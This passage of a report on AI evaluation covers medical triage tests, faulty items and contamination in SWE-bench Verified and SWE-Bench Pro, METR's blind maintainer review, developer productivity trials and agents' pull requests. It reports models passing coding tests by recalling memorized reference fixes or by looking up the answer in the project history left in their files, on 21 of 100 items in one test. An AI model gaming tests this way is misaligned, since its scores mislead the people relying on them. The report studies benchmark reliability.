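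Newer systems still make serious mistakes about where to send people for care, even when there is no user to leave out details. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 vignettes written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The product recommended too little care in 52% of the emergencies. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, its advice on borderline cases also shifted, mostly toward less urgent care, when the vignette included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. The odds of a shift were 11.7 times higher, with a wide interval of 3.7 to 36.6.

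*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, and GPT-5.5 did best. All three sometimes recommended too little care or missed warning signs, particularly in the most serious cases. These tests have no human users, so they can't measure how many of the models' errors a patient would notice, or how many new ones a patient would introduce.

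Some responses to the trial propose training users. *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) argues that someone needs to teach the public how to use commercial chatbots and asks whether the National Health Service should help. Training might get people to mention when a headache started, but people in pain may forget their training, and a chatbot can always ask when the headache started. *AI in primary care* (Payne, Bean and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping chatbots in a supporting role for now, writing notes and summarizing records for clinicians.

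A larger trial in China may provide a better answer. Its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025), lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned people to DeepSeek or a search engine and planned to compare them with the model alone and with doctors, according to Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*. The results do not seem to have been published. They would show whether the Oxford finding holds for another model and country, though DeepSeek's models have changed since then.

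In the meantime, researchers could reuse the 1,800 public chatbot conversations from the Oxford trial. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) has already used some of them to rate how the models communicate. Sending the users' opening messages to a current model would show whether it asks the gallstones patient where the pain is, but not what the patient would do next, because the users' later messages were replies to a model from 2024.

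## SWE-bench: real bug reports as a test set

Software projects keep unusually complete records of real cases. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, anyone can read a bug report, the discussion that followed and the change that fixed the bug. Many projects also include automated tests, so a computer can check a new fix without an expert or a rubric. In 2023, researchers used these records to build SWE-bench. Its successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, became standard measures of how well AI models program. OpenAI recommended each in turn and later withdrew its support, mainly because many items were faulty.

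### From a bug report to a test item

A SWE-bench item has four parts:

- The bug report, in the words of the person who wrote it.
- The project's code as it was before the fix.
- The reference fix, which is the human-written change that resolved the report.
- The hidden tests. Some fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone. Others pass both before and after, and catch a fix that breaks something else.

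The model gets only the report and the old code. It edits the files, and it solves the item if the new version passes all the hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reports that the function kernS crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it uses a variable before giving it a value. The model has to find the function, work out why the variable has no value and repair the code. The hidden test runs kernS on the same text and checks the result, so any working repair passes.

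Earlier programming benchmarks were closer to exam questions. Each HumanEval problem, for example, describes one short function for the model to write. SWE-bench was a step up, Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, because the model has to find its way around a large body of code, use tools to search and edit it, and fix a problem that a real user had. The short puzzles had also been online for a long time. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study of HumanEval and a similar set, which found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the puzzles most and least similar to their training data.

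However, SWE-bench's 2,294 items come from only 12 Python projects, and 850 of them come from the web framework Django, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026).

### From 1,699 items to 500

In 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team checked whether the benchmark's items were fair. They asked 93 professional developers to review a random sample of 1,699 items. Three developers separately rated each item from 0 to 3 for two problems, a vague bug report and tests that would reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed an item if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 for either problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the items for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. Because of these and a few other problems, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample.

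One of the unfair items came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether he was missing something. The project's developers decided to phase the setting out, so the hidden test requires a warning with the particular wording they agreed on in a later discussion. A model that made the setting work would have fixed the bug as reported and failed the test.

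The 68.3% is high partly because one objection was enough to remove an item, and OpenAI accepted that this would discard some good items. Each of the three reviewers presumably flagged between 32% and 68% of the items. The rate would be 68% if they always agreed and about 32% if they judged independently, because 1 − 0.68³ is roughly 0.69.

About 540 items remained. OpenAI kept as many of the time-consuming ones as it could and drew the rest at random to make the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Some of the rise may be because the new set has fewer time-consuming items, but average scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, which suggests that removing unfair items raised scores too.

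The review also removed an ordinary part of a programmer's work, working out what a vague report means. Brand and Denain call the remaining items a somewhat biased subset of real coding, with clear reports and well-defined solutions. In that respect the items became more like vignettes. Most are also small. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the items and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. These estimates may be too low, since engineers who tried four items from the shortest group took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

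### The audit of February 2026

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. The remaining failures could have come from the models or from faulty test items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated this by auditing the 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

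The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these 138 items (59.4%). In 49 items, the tests passed only fixes written in a particular way. In 26, the tests checked for behavior not described in the report. The other 7 had various problems.

An item from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has an overly strict test. Pylint can also draw diagrams of a program's structure, and a user reported that these ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. He gave an example of the output he wanted. The reference fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, but the user's report never mentions that name. If a model's fix read the hints correctly and drew the right diagram but called the function `read_hint`, the test file would stop with an error before checking any diagrams, because `get_annotation` did not exist.

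One item from SymPy has tests that cover more than the bug report. The function `nthroot_mod` takes three numbers a, n and p, and looks for values of x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses a solution when a is a multiple of p. For example, when a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, x = 0 is a solution because 0⁵ and a both leave a remainder of 0. A short check for this case fixes the reported bug.

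But the programmer who wrote the reference fix had resolved three bug reports at once, and the item includes only one of them. His change also made the function work when p is not prime. With p = 15, n = 2 and a = 4, it should find 2, 7, 8 and 13. The item doesn't include this requirement, but the tests cover all three reports. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

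The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 items, or about 16%, are faulty. The 59.4% does not apply to all 500 because OpenAI examined the items a strong model had trouble with, and unfair tests are one cause of such trouble. Nobody audited the other 362 items, so the true share could be higher. Since o3 solved those items consistently, their tests are very unlikely to be impossible to pass, but they could be too easy.

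In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. They inspected 40 of the items that none of the five leading systems could solve, judged 14 to be invalid, and applied that rate to the remaining unsolved items. OpenAI found a higher share of faults, and its figure is better because it checked more items with more reviewers. Epoch AI, the research group that published the earlier estimate, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

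### Fixes that models had already seen

A model that failed all 82 faulty items could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Models have since scored well above that. Morph, a company that sells tools for AI coding, lists scores reported by the models' developers, the highest being 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. A model with that score failed only 25 items, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones.

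Some of those passes may reflect skill, since a strong model can use the way a project names its functions to guess what its developers would have written. But a model can also pass by reproducing a reference fix it has memorized, and the projects in SWE-bench are public code of the kind that AI developers use for training.

OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that seemed almost impossible. One Django item required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added this setting around version 4.1, and then implemented it.

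The company then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for recall. GPT-5, which had the full item, questioned each model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. The company separately checked for new details in the answers and for hints that GPT-5 had given away. All three models could reproduce parts of some items. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact line that the fix had changed after being given little more than the item's identification number.

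This is much stronger evidence of contamination than researchers found for medical questions, because a model could often guess a plausible question from the answer choices but could hardly guess a line number. But OpenAI published only selected examples, without counting how many items each model could recall, so the effect on the scores is still unknown.

Recall matters most on faulty items. The kernS bug report contains everything needed, so a capable model gains little from remembering the reference fix. For the pylint bug, neither the report nor the old code contains the name of the function, so a model can reliably get it only from memory. OpenAI reports evidence that models that had seen the items were more likely to succeed for this reason. If two models were equally good at programming but one had memorized the missing details of 20 faulty items, that model would score 4 points higher,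 which is most of the progress the best models had made in the previous six months.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. In the meantime, it suggested SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, designed *SWE-Bench Pro* as a harder test with less risk of contamination. It has 1,865 items from 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are held back, and 276 come from the private code of 18 startups. The average reference fix changes 107 lines in four files, compared with about 5 lines for SWE-bench Verified items that take under 15 minutes.

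Deng and colleagues chose public projects whose licenses require anyone who reuses the code to share their own under the same terms, hoping this would deter AI companies from training on it. They also tried to repair vague reports instead of discarding them. Human experts added a list of requirements to each item and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests would use, which should prevent the pylint problem.

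At launch, the best models scored about 23% on the public items, and eight months later the best score was 80.3%. Better models account for some of this rise, but how people run them also matters. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at launch, and Scale Labs now lists it at 41.8% on the same items. Scale has run some models with a limit of 50 steps and others with 250, so GPT-5 probably gained from a more generous set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o scored 23% with one set of tools and 33.2% with another.

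Morph lists four recent models that Scale ran with the same tools on both sets, and they scored between 5 and 16 points lower on the startups' private code. GPT-5.4 came second among the four on public code and last on private code, although the margins of error are about 6 points. The private code may simply be harder, but those results are still more useful to a company with its own private code.

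### The audit of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI retracted the recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro it had made five months earlier. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a check of the 731 public items. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged item by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken items, or 27.4% of the total. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged item and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the total. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the items are broken.

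Adding requirements by hand had created new mistakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an item from Open Library, an online book catalog. The instructions ask for one space but the hidden test expects two, so a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions.

OpenAI had something to gain from dropping the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But others had also found problems with the benchmark. Artificial Analysis had already removed it from the index in June because some models were copying the answers. The team behind Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, rejected about a third of the hardest items it considered from more than 30 benchmarks. The rejected items included one from SWE-Bench Pro whose tests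 required labels and log messages that the instructions never specified.

Models could copy the reference fix without having memorized it, because Scale had left the full history of changes to the code, including that fix, in the files they worked with. Morph cites a user's test in which Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the answer this way on 21 of 100 items.

### Faults that raise scores and faults that lower them

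The first reviewers of SWE-bench worried mainly that it made models look worse than they were. The later audits found errors in both directions.

| Fault | Example | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| The test requires a detail that the report leaves out | The function name in the pylint item | Lower, unless the model recalls or guesses it |
| The tests cover other bugs too | Numbers that are not prime in the SymPy item | Lower |
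| The instructions contradict the test | One space or two in Open Library | Lower |
| The tests check too little | An incomplete fix passes | Higher |
| The model can find the reference fix | The project history in SWE-Bench Pro | Higher |
| The model remembers the reference fix | The comment that Claude Opus 4.5 quoted | Higher |

Tests that check too little are easy to miss because nobody complains when a solution passes. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all public items, while the AI agents judged it to be the main fault in 4.1%.

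Errors in the two directions do not simply cancel out. Suppose a model's fixes are really correct on a share s of the items, and the tests reject a share r of correct fixes and accept a share a of incorrect ones. The score will be:

score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

According to Morph, an audit by Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, found that the tests in SWE-Bench Pro rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted incorrect ones 8.5% of the time. At those rates, a model that correctly solves 20% of the items would score 22%, and one that solves 90% would score 69%. The gap between them would shrink from 70 percentage points to 47.

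On these figures, even a perfect programmer would score only 76%, so a model that only writes correct code should not be able to reach 80.3%. OpenAI's count leads to a similar result. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved items, but the engineers found only 482 without a fault, so the model must have passed at least 105 faulty ones. Tests that check too little could account for up to 69 of these. The model must have passed the remaining 36 or more some other way, such as by guessing, recall or copying.

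### Scale's new version and later scores

Scale AI does not seem to have published a direct reply to OpenAI. On September 22, 2026, it released a second version of the public set with 642 items, which Morph describes as validated. Models now work offline, and their results are graded in a fresh copy of the environment. Scale reports that the reference fixes pass on all 642 items.

That check would not catch most of the faults OpenAI described. A reference fix passes even an overly strict test, because programmers wrote the two together. The new set is only 89 items smaller than the old one, but OpenAI counted 200 to 249 broken items. Scale must have repaired more than 100 of them, disagreed with OpenAI about them or left them in. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual items, as Ganhotra points out.

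Some developers still report results on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 5.5, released on the same day as the new version, has the highest score so far, 89.9%. OpenAI has published no score for GPT-6 Astra. Even before the July audit, developers had added warnings to their own results. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it mentioned evidence of memorization next to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some items.

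Developers also report results on private tests. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal OpenAI benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model. Secrecy protects such a test from contamination, but nobody outside the company can check it for problems like the pylint one. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with audit results, a list of the tests' hidden requirements and a separate score for the sound items. A buyer could then see whether a model's lead comes from the faulty items.

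### Bug reports without the conversation

Many of these faults arise because a SWE-bench item contains only the opening message of a bug report. That message usually starts a conversation in which someone asks for details and the project's maintainers decide how much to change and what to call things. The reference fix and its tests reflect those decisions. OpenAI makes the same point about reports "originally created for human collaboration."

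A programmer who got the scikit-learn report could ask whether to repair the setting or remove it, but the model has no one to ask. In the medical and legal consultations, a model that failed to ask for a missing fact made a mistake, because the simulated patient or client could have supplied it. In SWE-bench, the model has to guess even if it recognizes that information is missing.

SWE-bench Verified handled this by removing vague items, and SWE-Bench Pro by writing the missing details into the instructions. The second approach can supply too much detail. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) shows the instructions for adding Google Books as a data source to Open Library, which run to 6,008 characters and mention about 39 names from the code. Someone had already made many of the decisions a programmer would normally make, much as the writer of the kidney-stone question had already ordered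 the ultrasound.

Newer benchmarks keep the request short and put more work into the grading. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), engineers wrote 100 new requests for changes to real projects. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Before using an item, Pigott checked that the reference solution got full marks and that the unchanged code got none. Nearly half of the items also come with other trial solutions to check the grader. It should pass alternative solutions that work, a check that would have exposed the pylint test, and fail lazy ones, which catches tests that check too little.

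Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on this benchmark and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which uses criteria from open-source maintainers, the same two models came first and second with 45.5% and 42.8%. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, finds that models still have trouble inferring what users want and respecting unwritten constraints.

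The fall from 89.9% on SWE-Bench Pro to 67.3% or 45.5% does not measure how much the old scores were inflated, because the new items are larger, the scoring is different, and Pigott chose items that current models found hard. Choosing hard items also tends to bring in faulty ones, as happened with OpenAI's 138 items, so trial solutions would be especially useful for the half of the benchmark that still lacks them.

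## Whether software maintainers would accept the code

On a real project, a programmer submits a fix as a pull request, a proposed change that others can read and comment on. Even if the fix passes the tests, a maintainer still decides whether to merge it into the project's official code. Maintainers have to work with that code for years, so they may turn down a fix that works but is hard to read or doesn't follow the project's conventions.

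### METR's blind review

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, and the others work on the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. Five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 wrote the changes as attempts at 95 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

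METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. It also mixed in 47 of the reference fixes, which the projects had originally merged. The maintainers rated the average reference fix as 90% of the way to being mergeable but accepted only 68% of them, so competent reviewers can evidently disagree about the final details.

A model should not lose points for this disagreement, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

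adjusted score = share accepted / 0.68

Maintainers accept 68% of the reference fixes, so if they accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The automatic score needs no adjustment, because every reference fix passes the tests.

Maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 points below the automatic score after the adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. By our calculation, about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the changes that passed the tests, or 58% after adjustment. METR says roughly half of these changes would not be merged even after adjustment, slightly more than the 42% these averages imply.

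The size of the gap depends heavily on the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 fixes. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and the adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end and 29 at the high end. METR's published margins leave this uncertainty out.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. Maintainers may have recognized some of the old human fixes, which would make the baseline too high and the models look worse. The human fixes had already been through review, while each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code.

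The maintainers also reviewed the code without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request. Those checks catch style errors, which an agent could have fixed before anyone read the code. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and a real project would usually require tests.

### Why the maintainers said no

METR sorted most rejections into three groups: changes that didn't solve the reported problem or had bugs, changes that broke other code, and changes that worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's standards. Even the first group had passed the hidden tests, so the tests must have checked too little.

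The unadjusted gap between test results and maintainers' judgments fell from 34.9 points to 23.8 when the standard was loosened from mergeable to at least 80% of the way there. A good part of the gap therefore came from changes that still needed polish.

A change can also duplicate or overlook something elsewhere in the project. In one example from *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026), an agent updated some documentation, and a reviewer pointed it to a more commonly used function in a file the agent hadn't touched. About 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change. Farrag found no clear difference between agents' and people's pull requests in how this share varied with project size.

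Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its changes that passed failed to solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. These differences affect how the models rank. METR estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time.

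| Model | Attempts that passed the tests | Time horizon according to tests | Time horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but ties for last in the maintainers' judgment. These estimates are rough, because few SWE-bench Verified tasks take people only two minutes or several hours, and five models are too few to measure rank agreement. Still, a team choosing between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have learned little from their nearly equal test results.

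### Was the gap widening?

The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. METR treats this as weak evidence, since the standard error is 5.5 points. When it left out GPT-5, which did not set a record on the benchmark, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the gap between the acceptance rate and the automatic score narrowed.

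Even if the gap is really widening, the cause could be that models pass more tests, not that they are getting worse at the things maintainers care about. Suppose maintainers always accept 58% of the changes that pass the tests. A model that passes on 32% of items, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, would then have a gap of about 13 points, and one that passes on 66%, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, would have a gap of about 28. The gap would grow by roughly 12 points a year, which is more than METR observed.

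Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects gaps like this to close fast, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Nobody seems to have repeated the blind review with newer models. The closest substitute is Cognition's FrontierCode, first released in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers wrote its grading criteria and spent over 40 hours on each task, according to a company blog by Hyrax (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on its hardest tasks, 13.4%. Because those tasks were chosen to be hard, the score is weak evidence of how often maintainers would accept the model's everyday work.

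### One valid fix in 27

METR counted every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, it had the maintainers review 31 failing changes, which covered 27 issues. They found a valid change for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%). This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found many tests that reject correct fixes.

Much of the difference comes from which items each group examined. OpenAI examined only items that a strong model had trouble with, and unfair tests are likely to be more common among those. METR's failing changes came from a pilot and a later check, and some may have failed fair tests because the model wrote a bad fix. METR's sample also covered only three projects, not including pylint or SymPy, the sources of OpenAI's best-known examples.

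The two groups also counted different things. OpenAI checked whether a test could reject a correct fix, while METR checked whether a maintainer would merge a model's change that had failed the tests. An unfair test doesn't change the result if the model's fix was wrong anyway, and a maintainer may reject a correct fix for its style.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 8 of the 27 issues had unfair tests and the models really fixed the bug in 3 of those 8. If maintainers accepted 39% of these working fixes, the same share as for changes that passed the tests, they would accept about one. METR's result is therefore compatible with many faulty tests.

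The sample is also very small and wasn't random. The 95% Wilson interval for 1 in 27 runs from about 1% to 18%. Even if maintainers would have accepted 18% of the failing changes, METR's adjusted gap would shrink only from 24 points to about 13, so faulty tests are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

### Developers who worked more slowly with AI

A year earlier, METR had run a randomized trial to test whether AI saves developers time, which a maintainer's verdict on a finished change doesn't show (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large projects where they had worked for an average of five years. A virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

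Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate corrects for that.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts 38%. Benchmark results had encouraged this optimism, because leading models could then solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

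Becker and colleagues think over-optimism partly explains the slowdown, since the developers were free to ignore the AI but kept using it because they wrongly believed it was saving them time. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects extremely well, including unwritten rules that the AI did not use. The researchers point out that the result may not apply to a programmer starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code.

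### Faster since then, by an unknown amount

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

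These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed withheld some of their tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. If developers withhold such tasks, the trial measures AI mainly on work where it makes less difference. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.

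*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent analysis of the data, found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. Developers therefore seem to have some ability to predict where AI will help, but the analysis can't measure the speedup on tasks they never submitted.

People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates, of 1.4 to 2 times, for how much more valuable their work had become. AI can help people quickly build things that were not worth building before, which raises speed more than value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and the first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. METR's own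 staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the newest experiment, avoids the problem of finding people willing to work without AI by giving every participant a model. In this pilot, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. This is good evidence that better models save time on at least one task. But the pilot didn't measure how either group would have done without AI, and it judged the code by running time, which is easier to measure than whether a maintainer would want it.

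Data from AI companies also points to large gains, though it is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree.

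This evidence suggests that the slowdown of early 2025 no longer applies to most developers, but there is no reliable figure for how much time AI now saves them.

### More code, about the same output

A company can write code faster without finishing more software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data on 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all. Coding agents increased the number of pull requests by 23%. The number of completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

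Code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Like METR's maintainers, they objected to more than code that failed to run. The study measures what happened when a firm adopted the tools, regardless of how much its engineers used them, so heavy users may have gained more.

Another team found a similar pattern among individual developers. AI tools raised their coding activity by up to 180%, but the developers released only 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*.

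### Acceptance in real projects

Maintainers merge most of the AI-written changes they receive. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that they merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. The closest match to SWE-bench is the set of 8,106 bug fixes in *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), of which maintainers merged 65%. Of those they closed without merging, 18.1% failed tests and 15.3% were wrong or incomplete. Another 22.1% were unnecessary because someone else had already fixed the problem, so a rejection does not always mean the code was bad.

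These rates are well above the 39% in METR's review, even though METR's figure covers only changes that had passed the tests. In practice, a developer chooses which jobs to give an agent, can discard a bad attempt before anyone sees it, and can revise the rest. Farrag notes that many pull requests by agents come from the accounts of people who regularly work on the project.

Code can be merged without close review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked at 364 merged pull requests from agents and found no visible feedback or edits by a reviewer in 79.1% of them. Only 1 of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex, which has the highest merge rate of the five agents, showed any such feedback or edits. The developers may have checked the code privately before submitting it, or hardly at all.

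Comparisons between agents' and people's work depend on which projects each contributes to. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers code that sets up servers and cloud services. Maintainers merged 87.4% of the pull requests in which an agent's role was not disclosed and 78.9% of those from humans. Within the same project, however, the agents' merge rate was 4 percentage points lower than the human rate.

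Agents can have a higher overall merge rate than people even if their rate is lower in every project. In an invented example, an easygoing project merges 94% of human changes and 90% of agents' changes, and a strict one merges 64% and 60%. If agents send nine in ten of their changes to the easygoing project, their overall rate is 87%. If people split theirs evenly between the two projects, their overall rate is 79%.

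*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found a similar disadvantage for 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. Projects accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of human ones. Changes that needed revision took about the same amount of rework in both groups. Acceptance also varied by project in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which covers fixes for slow software. It was 33% in projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent changes and 84% in those that had merged over 90%.

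Once merged, AI-written code seems to be about as reliable as human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged changes from agents with as many from people and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs at a similar or lower rate. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked how often projects undid a merged change within 90 days. Projects undid Codex's changes about half as often as people's and Devin's about 1.3 times as often, while the rates for three other agents did not differ clearly from the human rate. These results cover only changes that someone had already accepted, and agents tend to get simpler jobs.

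Maintainers spend time even on the changes they reject. Rudra (2026) reports in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that a Linux Foundation survey estimated about a quarter of incoming pull requests to be "AI slop", or low-value generated work. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that large projects have the most of it and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern.

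Some rejections have little to do with the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers usually gave no reason for closing or flagging these pull requests, and that one reason they did give was "looks AI to me." METR's blind review limited this kind of prejudice, though maintainers could still guess from the style that AI had written the code.

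Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database software Apache DataFusion, saw its open pull requests rise from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. One account submitted 12 in under three hours. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, he writes that much AI code is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or a problem nobody has. A benchmark can't test for that because each task starts from a problem someone has already decided to fix.

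Maintainers of smaller projects can have a better experience. Miguel de Icaza estimates that 80% of the pull requests for SwiftTerm, his terminal software, now involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that within about a year the fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right. Users who once sent him only a complaint can now include a fix.

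## Tests written and graded by practitioners: GDPval and HealthBench

Open-source projects publish bug reports and the accepted fixes, but law firms and clinics keep most of their work private. Hidden tests also can't check a legal memo or a treatment plan, so researchers who test models on such work ask practitioners to write the tasks and judge the answers. OpenAI has built two of the best-known tests of this kind. GDPval covers desk work in 44 occupations, and HealthBench covers conversations about health.

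### From an occupation to a task

OpenAI wanted GDPval to measure work that matters to the economy, so it chose occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Within each sector, it took the occupations with the highest total wages, as long as at least 60% of the work was digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year and include lawyers, nurses, software developers and concierges.

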